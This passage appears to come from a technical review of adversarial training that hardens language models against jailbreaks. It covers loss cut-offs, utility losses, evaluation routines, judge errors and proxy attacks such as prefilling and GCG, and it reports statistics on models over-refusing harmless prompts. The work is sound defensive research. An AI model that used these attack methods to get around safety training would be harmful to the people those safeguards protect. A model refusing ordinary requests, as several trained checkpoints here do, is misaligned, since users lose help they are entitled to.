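CAT's unlikelihood loss, or "away" loss, keeps lowering the probability of a harmful response however low it already is, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs. In preliminary experiments, this loss had tended to dominate training, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. The team saw similar problems with the "toward" loss.

A cut-off nearly switches a term off once it has fallen far enough. For a loss $L'$ and a cut-off $c$, the rule that achieves this is

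$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c \end{cases}$$

Below the cut-off, the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. The formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, so it flattens losses above $c$ instead. With that formula, a model that rarely refused would get almost no gradient towards refusing, and the away loss would reach full strength only after the harmful answer had become very unlikely. The appendix describes the intended behaviour, clamping values below the cut-off.

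The confusion arises because the listed cut-offs, 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss, suit losses that training minimises, while the printed formula would work for losses that training maximises, with the signs of the cut-offs reversed. Fu and Wang reprint the formula with the inequality in the same direction, so a developer who copies it from either paper should reverse the inequality.

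The cut-offs are easier to interpret as probabilities. The away loss switches off when $\log p$ falls below −5, which means $p$ is below about 0.7%. The toward loss switches off when $q$ is above about 61%. Fu and Wang relaxed these settings to −3 and 1.0, which correspond to about 5% and 37%, so both safety losses switch off sooner and the utility loss drives more of the run.

They relaxed the cut-offs because the original settings made some models much less helpful. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after a correction for length.

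| Model | Before training | CAT, looser cut-offs | CAT, original cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

The looser cut-offs made four of the six models more helpful, made almost no difference to Llama 2 and made Llama 3.1 less helpful. Every model still lost far more helpfulness in training than the looser cut-offs recovered. Fu and Wang do not report how robust the models were with the original cut-offs, so we can't tell how the looser ones affected robustness.

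By contrast, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed the cut-offs entirely in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, both for their method, DAT, and for the CAT models they compared it with. DAT uses a second language model to write varied harmful prompts and then applies continuous attacks to them. They removed the cut-offs because they had found that this improved robustness, but they describe the finding as preliminary and do not report results with and without cut-offs.

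The two choices need not conflict, because Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs to gain robustness, while Fu and Wang loosened them to gain helpfulness. The cut-offs may trade robustness against helpfulness. They also used very different attacks. Fu and Wang limited how far an attack could move each token's vector, while Hu and colleagues in effect set no limit and controlled the attack by its number of steps.

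If the drift explanation is right, cut-offs should make a late decline more likely, because they suddenly weaken the safety terms while the utility loss continues. Removing the cut-offs should make over-refusal more likely instead. Neither paper reports how robustness changes during training under different cut-offs, so this prediction is untested.

### The embedding penalty in ER-CAT

Fu and Wang relaxed the cut-offs as part of a larger change to CAT. They had proved that, in a simplified, linear version of a language model, training on continuous attacks puts an upper limit on the model's error under attacks on its actual input. The limit falls as the continuous attacks get larger. It is also lower when none of the singular values of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, is very large or very small. These values measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different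 directions.

Their method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty on how much the singular values $\sigma_i$ vary around their mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \gamma \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

On Vicuna, ER-CAT scored 65.1% on the helpfulness comparison, against 36.7% for CAT. GCG's ASR rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%, but PAIR's doubled from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT was much less helpful than CAT, scoring 29.7% against 45.7%.

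The gain on Vicuna is hard to attribute to the penalty because Fu and Wang also changed the safety weight. They gave the toward and away losses a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower safety weight alone could make a model more helpful and somewhat easier to attack. They varied $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 1.0 and saw no consistent effect on helpfulness or robustness. A run with the lower safety weight and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes, but they do not report one.

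### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

The utility loss in R2D2 and CAT is cross-entropy, which trains the model to predict the replies in a set of conversations. Several later methods use the KL divergence instead. It measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k p_0(k)\,\log\frac{p_0(k)}{p(k)}$$

Here $p_0(k)$ and $p(k)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to each possible next token $k$. With only two possible tokens, the gradient with respect to the score is $p - p_0$, which is zero when the two models agree and grows in magnitude as their probabilities diverge.

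Cross-entropy can keep changing a model that was already helpful, because it trains the model to imitate someone else's replies. The KL term only pulls the model back towards its own earlier behaviour, so it should cause less aimless drift if the safety terms fade. But the original model was easy to attack, and the KL term is computed only on harmless prompts, so nothing stops the model from regaining its old weaknesses as it returns to its old behaviour.

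Sheshadri and colleagues used cross-entropy for Llama 2 and KL for Llama 3, and say that KL generally worked better. Their published runs can't confirm this because each loss was used on a different model. Latent adversarial training slightly reduced the share of harmless requests that each model answered, from 100% to 99.8% for Llama 3 and from 97.6% to 96.2% for Llama 2.

Hu and colleagues also switched to KL based on preliminary results, but the switch did not prevent over-refusal. Their CAT version of Llama 3 8B, trained with KL, complied with 46.4% of XSTest prompts, down from 66.0%, and the DAT version had the same score.

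If the original model already refuses too much, KL preserves those refusals. Coalson and Hong used KL for most of their models but ordinary fine-tuning for those with poor initial compliance, such as Llama 2 7B.

The source of the training replies matters too. Coalson and Hong had each model write its own refusals and helpful answers before training. On Gemma 2 2B, ASR was 46.8% lower and compliance 5.6% higher than with replies from fixed datasets. They suggest that a model trained on another model's replies learns irrelevant differences in style. The experiment changed the refusals and the helpful answers together, so it does not show which mattered more.

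### Harmless prompts that look harmful

An ordinary conversation about gardening teaches a model little about the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, because a model that refuses every request that mentions killing can still do well on such data. Prompts such as "how do I kill a Linux process?" directly train the model not to use that shortcut.

Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest prompts among their 4,700 harmless training prompts. Their method finds a direction in the model's activations that triggers refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far, so the model has to develop several independent ways of refusing. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

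| Model | Before training | CAT | Coalson and Hong's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 20% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 18% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 64% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 58% | 96% |

The comparison favours their method because they trained it on the other 200 prompts from the same collection of 250, while CAT was not trained on them. Hu and colleagues discount the high XSTest score of circuit breakers for the same reason, since that defence's training data also included XSTest. With 50 test prompts, a score of 90% also has a sampling error of about four percentage points. A team that trains on one collection of lookalike prompts needs a different collection to measure over-refusal.

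These prompts could reduce a late decline in robustness or make it worse. They teach the model to distinguish requests by their meaning, which should let it regain helpfulness without becoming more likely to answer harmful requests. But they also train it to answer prompts that resemble attacks more closely than ordinary conversation does, so they might weaken refusals near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

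Coalson and Hong offer some evidence that a late decline is avoidable. On Gemma 2 2B, average ASR fell steadily from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round, while compliance stayed about the same. But they do not report the same run without the lookalike prompts, and their method differs from CAT in its attacks and utility loss.

### Fixed, scheduled and adjusted weights

CAT, ER-CAT, DAT and Coalson and Hong's method all use fixed weights. Coalson and Hong tested several values on Gemma 2 2B. Raising the utility weight from 0 to 2 increased compliance from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average ASR rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Most of the change came between weights of 0 and 1, and they chose 1 for their main experiments.

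This is a good trade-off, but it may not hold for other methods or models. For DAT, Hu and colleagues gave the away, toward and utility losses weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 on Llama 3 8B, but 0.3, 0.7 and 0.25 on Qwen2.5 14B. Only the ratios between weights are worth comparing, because AdamW largely cancels any change in the overall size of the gradient. Doubling all three weights therefore has little effect.

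The balance between the safety and utility gradients can change during training even when the utility weight is fixed. A weight of 1 may be too low early on, when the safety gradients are large, and too high later, when they have shrunk. A schedule that lowers the weight during training could correct this, but the model usually recovers its helpfulness over the same period, and a schedule set in advance can't respond if the recovery takes longer than expected.

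Developers could instead adjust the weight to hold benign compliance at a chosen floor. After each measurement, they would update the utility weight $\alpha_u$ by

$$\alpha_u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha_u + \eta\,(c^* - c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the measured compliance, $c^*$ is the floor and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a floor of 90%, a measured compliance of 84% and $\eta$ = 2, the weight rises by 0.12. Once compliance passes the floor, the weight starts to fall, so the utility loss loses influence when the model no longer needs it.

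If the utility loss does cause late declines, this rule should reduce them more reliably than a fixed weight. In the earlier example, halving the utility weight would halve both the probability at which a training attack settles, from 5% to 2.5%, and the drift on attacks outside the set. The rule depends on accurate measurements, though. With 250 harmless prompts, a compliance rate of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a developer who adjusts the weight after every small dip will mostly be responding to noise.

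The floor has to cover answer quality as well as compliance. A rule based on compliance alone would lower the utility weight too soon if compliance recovered before answer quality did.

### Correcting over-refusal after training

Developers can also change the balance after training. If they trained a LoRA adapter, they can scale it down, as Dékány and colleagues did, and measure robustness and compliance at several strengths. Each strength needs testing but no further training, so a team can compare many of them. But scaling the adapter down weakens everything it does, including the refusals the team wants to keep.

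A short round of extra training on harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses is more selective, but if that round contains no attacks, the loss has no safety terms and nothing in it protects the model's robustness. Mixing in some harmful requests under attack would restore that protection. Either way, the extra training produces a new checkpoint, and the attack success rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

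## Measuring robustness and helpfulness at each checkpoint

A team has to test every checkpoint the same way to track robustness and helpfulness through a training run. The tests must be fast enough to repeat ten or twenty times, yet precise enough to distinguish checkpoints that differ by a few percentage points. Strong attacks are too slow to run that often, so most robustness tests have to use faster ones.

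### A measurement routine

The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up only about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and a LoRA adapter takes up far less, so a team can save more checkpoints than it plans to test. It can test the extra ones later if it needs results between the checkpoints it tested first.

Evenly spaced checkpoints work best for finding a late decline. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* tested one defence after 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 training steps. That schedule tracks the rapid early changes closely, but a peak between 500 and 1,000 steps would be easy to miss. In a run of 500 updates, like R2D2's, saving every 50 updates gives ten checkpoints, with the original model as a baseline.

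A workable routine looks like this:

| Test | Checkpoints | Prompts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | All | 100 to 300 | One answer each |
| Continuous attack | All | The same | Fixed size limit and number of steps |
| GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks | A few, including the last | The same, or a fixed subset | New search against each checkpoint |
| Benign compliance | All | At least 250 harmless requests of several kinds | Normal chat format |
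| Answer quality | The same few | MT-Bench or similar | Normal chat format |

GCG and PAIR have to search for attacks again at each checkpoint, because new attacks on the translation model described earlier revealed a loss of robustness that the original attacks did not. Replaying old attacks as well takes little time and can show whether the model has lost its resistance to them.

### Prompts, answer length and decoding

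HarmBench's validation set has 100 behaviours, but 20 involve images, so only 80 apply to a text-only model. These are 40 standard requests, 20 that come with a supporting text and 20 that ask for copyrighted material. For the copyright requests, Mazeika and colleagues use a program that checks whether the model reproduced the protected text, so a model that tries to reproduce it but fails still passes.

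Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text. A high score on requests for this text may therefore reflect a design choice rather than a successful attack. A team that cares about refusals should report the copyright requests separately, which leaves only 60 behaviours for measuring refusals. It will usually need to add its own harmful requests and keep them separate from the training prompts and the 410 test behaviours.

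The number of tokens the model generates also affects the attack success rate (ASR), by up to 30% in Mazeika and colleagues' tests with a judge that looked for set phrases. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens. A shorter limit can cut an answer off before the model refuses, or before it reaches the harmful part. A checkpoint that has learned to open with a warning and then comply will look safer than it is if its answers are cut off at 50 tokens.

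They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This removes most of the randomness from a comparison of checkpoints. But users usually receive sampled answers, and a greedy test will miss a harmful answer that appears once in 50 tries. A team can catch more of these answers by sampling several per prompt at the few checkpoints it tests with strong attacks.

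Schwinn and colleagues note that differences in other settings also make results hard to compare, including the chat template, the numerical precision of the weights and the version of the judge. These are easy to hold constant within one run. If the judge changes partway through, the team has to rescore the earlier answers.

### Judges that disagree

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same answers with two judges. The first counted an answer as a success for the attacker unless it was very short or contained a known refusal phrase. By that measure, attacks succeeded 40.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% on Llama 3 8B. The second judge was a language model that assessed the content of each answer, and with it the success rates were 18.4% and 17.2%.

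Most of the apparent gap came from punctuation. The first judge looked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 answers as successful attacks when they were refusals with curly apostrophes. Fine-tuning could easily change a model's punctuation, and the change would look like a late loss of robustness to a judge like this. The second judge may also be wrong, since Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked it against human labels.

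Judges that assess content can also react to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers, among other changes, could increase the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose the true ASR is 20% at two checkpoints, but the judge misses 5% of harmful answers at the first and 29% at the second. The measured ASR then falls from 19% to about 14%, and the model appears to have become more robust.

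False alarms are also a problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models and had people rate 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. The raters found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict on some requests.

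Judges do much better than this on a typical set of answers. The sample left out every answer that the first judge labeled safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. On a broader sample, HarmBench's validation judge agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time and its test judge 93.2%. But false alarms matter more as a model becomes more robust. If 3% of attacks truly succeed and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the other answers, about half of the reported successes are false.

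*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest corrected ASR. Comparing checkpoints this way requires measuring the precision at each one. If two checkpoints both have an ASR of 20%, but people confirm 50% of the flagged answers as harmful at one and 80% at the other, the corrected rates are 10% and 16%.

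With 300 prompts, an ASR of 20% means 60 flagged answers, few enough for a person to read. That person should also check some unflagged answers, because the correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. Adversarial training could cause other judging errors, and none of the four models had undergone it. The paper mentions that circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce gibberish in place of harmful text, may make judges less accurate still.

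### Cheap attacks that predict expensive ones

A proxy attack is a cheap attack used to predict how a model will fare against expensive ones. For *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, the researchers tested this idea on 33 open models with 300 harmful prompts. They first ran six expensive attacks:

| Attack | Method | Attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a string of tokens | 250 |
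| AmpleGCG | Uses a trained model to write such strings | 200 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Inserts the request into stored templates | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves variants of human-written jailbreaks | 100 |
| BEAST | Runs a faster search for a string of tokens | 40 |
| PAIR | Uses a second language model to rewrite the request | 25 |

This adds up to 727 attempts per prompt and more than seven million in all. An attempt worked only if two judges both found the answer harmful, and the researchers counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of its 727 attempts worked.

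They then tried to predict this combined ASR with three proxies. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling also sends it unchanged, but writes the first words of the model's answer, usually an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". The third is a continuous attack, which the paper calls an embedding-space attack.

Direct prompting came closest to ranking the models as the combined ASR did. Across six model families, its Spearman correlation with the combined ASR was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two proxies. Its Kendall coefficient was 0.83, so if there were no ties, it put about 92% of pairs of models in the same order as the combined ASR.

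Direct prompting was worse at predicting the attack success rate (ASR) itself, because plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, several of which had a direct ASR close to zero, the linear correlation was only 0.62. That was lower than for the other proxies, although direct prompting ranked the variants at least as well as they did. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* reports headline correlations of 0.87 (linear) and 0.94 (rank). Its workshop version gives 0.86 and 0.97, so small differences between these coefficients mean little.

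Direct prompting also needs enough prompts. With fewer than 50, it ranked the models less well than the embedding-space attack did. A robust model might comply with 2% of plain requests. At that rate, 50 prompts would produce no successes 36% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for 300 prompts.

The saving in GPU time is very large:

| Test | Time per prompt | One checkpoint, 300 prompts | Ten checkpoints |
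|---|---|---|---|
| All six attacks | 1,731 seconds | 144 hours | About 1,440 hours |
| Embedding-space attack | About 5 seconds | 25 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Direct prompting or prefilling | About 1 second | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |

Testing one checkpoint with all six attacks takes more GPU time than R2D2's entire training run, which took 128 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU. Even with only the 80 text behaviours in HarmBench's validation set, the six attacks would take about 38 GPU-hours per checkpoint.

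### Similar checkpoints are harder to rank

A proxy that ranks very different models well may still fail to find the best of several similar checkpoints. Suppose the true ASRs of a group of models have a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$, and the proxy's predictions have an independent error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The correlation between the predictions and the truth is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

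If the models vary by 25 points and the proxy's error is 9 points, its correlation with true ASR is 0.94. If a team uses the same proxy on checkpoints that vary by only 4 points, the correlation drops to 0.41. Given two checkpoints whose true ASRs differ by 4 points, the team would pick the better one only about 62% of the time. The proxy may do better in practice because checkpoints from one run are similar. Its error may be much the same on all of them, and shared errors cancel out in a comparison.

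The researchers also tested proxies on models at different stages of training. They trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps (the appendix lists runs of up to 1,000) and found a "generally monotonic and linear" relationship between each proxy and the combined ASR. In the main text they describe direct prompting as clearly the best at ranking these models, but in a caption they describe all three proxies as similar. For continuous adversarial training with CAPO, they had only four checkpoints (the original model and those after 75, 150 and 225 steps), and all three proxies also correlated highly with the combined ASR.

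The paper's discussion does not mention a late fall in robustness in either case. A monotonic relationship would not rule one out, because it means only that the proxy and the combined ASR rise and fall together. Both series start with an undefended or barely defended model and end with a hardened one, so much of the correlation could come from the large early improvement. The two series are therefore weak evidence that a proxy can locate a shallow peak near the end of a run.

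A proxy can even move in the wrong direction. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training lowered the direct ASR to zero but raised the ASR of PAIR. A team should therefore run at least one strong attack on the checkpoints that score best on the proxies, the checkpoints next to them and the last checkpoint.

The loss under a continuous attack could show smaller differences between checkpoints than a success rate can. It measures how unlikely the harmful answer remains, so it can differ between two checkpoints even if neither gives that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between this loss and the loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075.

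The researchers do not state how many models this result rests on, but the correlation and p-value together imply only four. With four points and no real relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-value is $1-|r|$, which is exactly 0.0075 for a correlation of 0.9925. All the models were versions of Gemma 2B that the researchers had trained with CAPO at different settings. CAPO itself trains against continuous attacks, so a checkpoint that has overfitted to them could do well on this proxy and badly against GCG.

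The attack also needs a size limit. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the loss fell to zero on every model they tried, which makes ranking the models impossible. An unlimited attack is still useful for checking the test. If even that attack fails, it is probably faulty, and the low ASR is weak evidence of robustness.

### Helpfulness in the chat format

A chat template adds markers to each message to distinguish the user's words from the model's. Developers usually attack a model with the template but run MMLU and ARC, two common tests of knowledge, without it. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that a model can then look useful on these tests while refusing most requests in chat. ARC is particularly poor at detecting refusals because it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model never has to write one.

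HARMLESS was written to measure refusals in chat. It contains 40 ordinary requests, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", with the same blunt wording as HarmBench's harmful requests. Each model received these requests in its chat template, and the refusals were counted by hand. The models were also asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template in place.

| Model | MMLU score without template | MMLU questions refused with template | HARMLESS requests answered |
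|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3% | 0 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 56.7% | 217 | 99% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 308 | 42.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 0 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 20 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 2 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 0 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 50.7% | 20 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.2% | – | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.0% | – | 95% |

(The 99% is the published figure, although 40 requests cannot produce it.)

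R2D2 refused more than half of the HARMLESS requests, but it scored slightly higher than Zephyr on MMLU. A team that relied on the usual version of MMLU would therefore have seen no loss.

Much of this depends on how requests are worded. R2D2's harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, which probably explains why it refused "Tell me a story" but not the polite version. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded harmful requests politely, R2D2 also complied with 12.5% of them, although GCG had never succeeded against it in their tests. They noticed that the judge had missed some harmful answers, so the true rate may be higher. MT-Bench does use the chat template, but its questions are worded differently from R2D2's training prompts and gave little sign of the refusals.

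The two chat tests also detect different problems. The CAT version of Zephyr answered almost every HARMLESS request but refused 217 MMLU questions, while the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini refused few MMLU questions but about a third of the HARMLESS requests. A team should therefore test several kinds of harmless prompt, including everyday questions, blunt and polite requests in the style of the harmful training prompts, and prompts that only look harmful, such as those in XSTest. It should report results for each kind separately, because an average could hide a model's refusal of nearly every prompt of one kind.

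### Sampling error

An ASR from a limited number of prompts is only an estimate of the rate on similar requests in general. If the true rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 10% and it is measured on 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between about 4% and 16%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

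The formula gives an error of zero when no attack succeeds, so it does not work in that case. A better approach is to find how high the true ASR could be before zero successes became unlikely. If the true ASR is 3%, the chance of no successes in 100 prompts is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a true ASR of about 3%.

| Prompts | Standard error at an ASR of 10% | Highest plausible ASR after no successes |
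|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.7 points | 7.2% |
| 80 | 3.4 points | 3.7% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.3% |

Small prompt sets are common because strong attacks are slow. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can add too much noise for fair comparisons. Picking the lowest of many noisy readings also biases the result downward.

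### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces noise in the comparison without requiring more prompts. Some requests are easy to jailbreak at every checkpoint and others are hard at every checkpoint. Neither kind affects the comparison, which depends only on the prompts whose result changes.

Suppose attacks succeed on 10 of 100 prompts at an early checkpoint and on 18 at a later one. If the team had used different prompts each time, the difference of 8 points would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and chance could easily explain it. But suppose the prompts are the same, and the results are as follows:

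| | Attack fails at the later checkpoint | Attack succeeds at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails at the early checkpoint** | 81 | 9 |
| **Attack succeeds at the early checkpoint** | 1 | 9 |

Results changed on ten prompts, and nine of those changes were for the worse. If the checkpoints were equally robust, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of nine to one or more extreme would occur only about 2% of the time. Comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt also reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.9 points to 3.1. The team can compare benign compliance the same way, by counting the harmless prompts that only one of the two checkpoints refuses.

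This calculation assumes that the results for different prompts change independently. That assumption is reasonable when GCG searches for a separate string for each request. It fails when the attack uses one string for all requests, because finding an effective string by chance can change many results at once. In that case, the team should repeat the search with several random seeds at each checkpoint and compare the difference between checkpoints with the differences between seeds.

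## Finding out why robustness fell in a particular run

When the attack success rate (ASR) starts rising during a run, a team needs more than the curve to find the cause. It can narrow down the possibilities by running more tests on its saved checkpoints. To confirm a cause, it usually has to retrain from one of those checkpoints with a single change.

### Checking that the rise is real

The rise has to exceed sampling error, and it should appear again when the team repeats the attack with a new random seed and scores the answers with another judge.

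Repeating the training with a new seed shows whether the recipe tends to produce a decline or whether this run was unlucky. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data with three seeds each. Compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, and the defender's ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across three seeds. A team that wants to change its recipe because of an eight-point rise in ASR should therefore repeat the training first, but a team that only has to choose a checkpoint from the current run can skip this step.

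Disagreement between judges can help explain a fall in robustness. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one judge to score checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning for harmful content and another to score them for compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness because the models gave some safe answers that were not refusals. If only the compliance score rises, the later checkpoints may be refusing less without giving attackers anything useful.

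### Testing every checkpoint against every bank of attacks

If a team runs the same attack with the same settings against each checkpoint, a higher attack success rate (ASR) means the model has become weaker against that attack. But if the attacker is also learning, the ASR can rise even while the model becomes more robust. To tell whether the model got weaker or the attacker got stronger, the team can save the set of attacks found against each checkpoint, then test every checkpoint against every set.

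The two invented grids below have the same ASRs (10%, 14% and 20%) on the diagonal, where each checkpoint is tested on the attacks found against it.

| Attacks found against | Stronger attacker: update 200 | Update 350 | Update 500 | Weaker model: update 200 | Update 350 | Update 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 200 | 10% | 7% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Update 350 | 19% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
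| Update 500 | 31% | 26% | 20% | 7% | 11% | 20% |

In the stronger-attacker grid, every bank works less well on later checkpoints, so the model has become more robust. But later banks work better on every checkpoint, so the attacker has improved even faster. In the weaker-model grid, every bank works better on later checkpoints, and the newest attacks work no better than the old ones against the model from update 200.

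Attacks often work best on the checkpoint they were built for, which inflates the diagonal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that removes a refusal-related direction from the model's activations. When they computed the direction from each model's own activations, the hardened Llama 2 model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. When they used the original model's direction on both, the hardened model was more robust. The uncertainty intervals for the 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, but the comparison shows why a team needs both stored and fresh attacks.

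Training on a bank also makes its attacks less effective, even if the model has become weaker against other attacks. The team should keep the test banks out of training and include one from outside the run, such as human-written jailbreaks. If the attacker is a trained model, the team can also freeze one version of it and have it write new attacks against each checkpoint. *SEAS* (2024) did this and reports that the ASR of each frozen attacker fell with every round of the defender's training, as did wrongful refusals of ambiguous prompts.

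Wallace and colleagues published a similar grid for the self-play training at OpenAI. In it, later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender. In the same kind of training, the attacker's success rate against the current defender repeatedly fell and recovered, while the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily.

### A co-trained attacker that became stronger

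Attack success against the current defender can be ambiguous, as in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, where it rose from 0.042 to 0.401. The November 2026 study had three runs, each with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and trained on the results, then repeated both steps. The defender then trained on up to 64 successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. It also trained on up to 32 harmless prompts so that it would keep answering them.

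The median attack success rate against the current defender was 0.042 over the first three attacker updates and 0.401 over the last three. On their own, these figures could mean that the defender had lost most of its robustness.

After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests outside the training set. The study tested these attacks on a frozen copy of the original defender. The share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from 4% to 73% in one run, from 0% to 58% in another, and from 0% to 81% in the third. Since this defender was frozen, the attacker had become much stronger.

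These banks fill only one column of the grid because the study did not replay them on later defenders, so it can't show whether the defender also became weaker. Some evidence suggests that it became more robust. The attacker's highest success rate against the current defender was 58%, 31% and 42% in the three runs, each lower than its final success rate against the original defender in the same run. But the two rates come from different requests, and a rate based on 26 requests has a sampling error of 8 to 10 points. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 2 in 56, so any gain in robustness probably didn't come from refusing everything.

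### What each cause predicts

Once the team has ruled out a stronger attacker, it can compare an early and a late checkpoint on five measurements. The table shows how each cause should change these measurements between the two checkpoints.

| Cause | ASR of stored training attacks | ASR of fresh attacks on training requests | ASR of fresh attacks on new requests | ASR of a different attack type | Benign compliance |
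|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Stays low | Stays low | Rises | Often rises | No particular change |
| Stale pool | Stays low | Rises | Rises | May not change | No particular change |
| Utility-driven drift | Stays low or rises slightly | Rises | Rises | Often rises | Level or rising |
| Reduced over-refusal | Stays low or rises slightly | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises clearly |

These predictions follow from how each cause is supposed to work. No published adversarial training run on a chat model appears to report all five measurements at several checkpoints.

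**Overfitting.** If the model has memorised the training requests, it will refuse them even under a fresh attack, but fresh attacks will work on new requests. If it has memorised the attack strings instead, fresh attacks will work on the training requests too, as they do when the pool is stale.

**If the pool of stored attacks is stale**, a fresh search finds weaknesses that those attacks miss, whether or not the request was in the training set, so both fresh-attack columns rise by similar amounts.

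**Utility-driven drift** after the safety gradients have faded looks much like the effect of a stale pool. The two can be parts of the same process, and the table isn't a reliable way to tell them apart.

**Reduced over-refusal.** The model refuses fewer requests of all kinds, so benign compliance and ASR rise together. Utility-driven drift can also raise both, so the team needs the matched prompts described below to distinguish the two causes.

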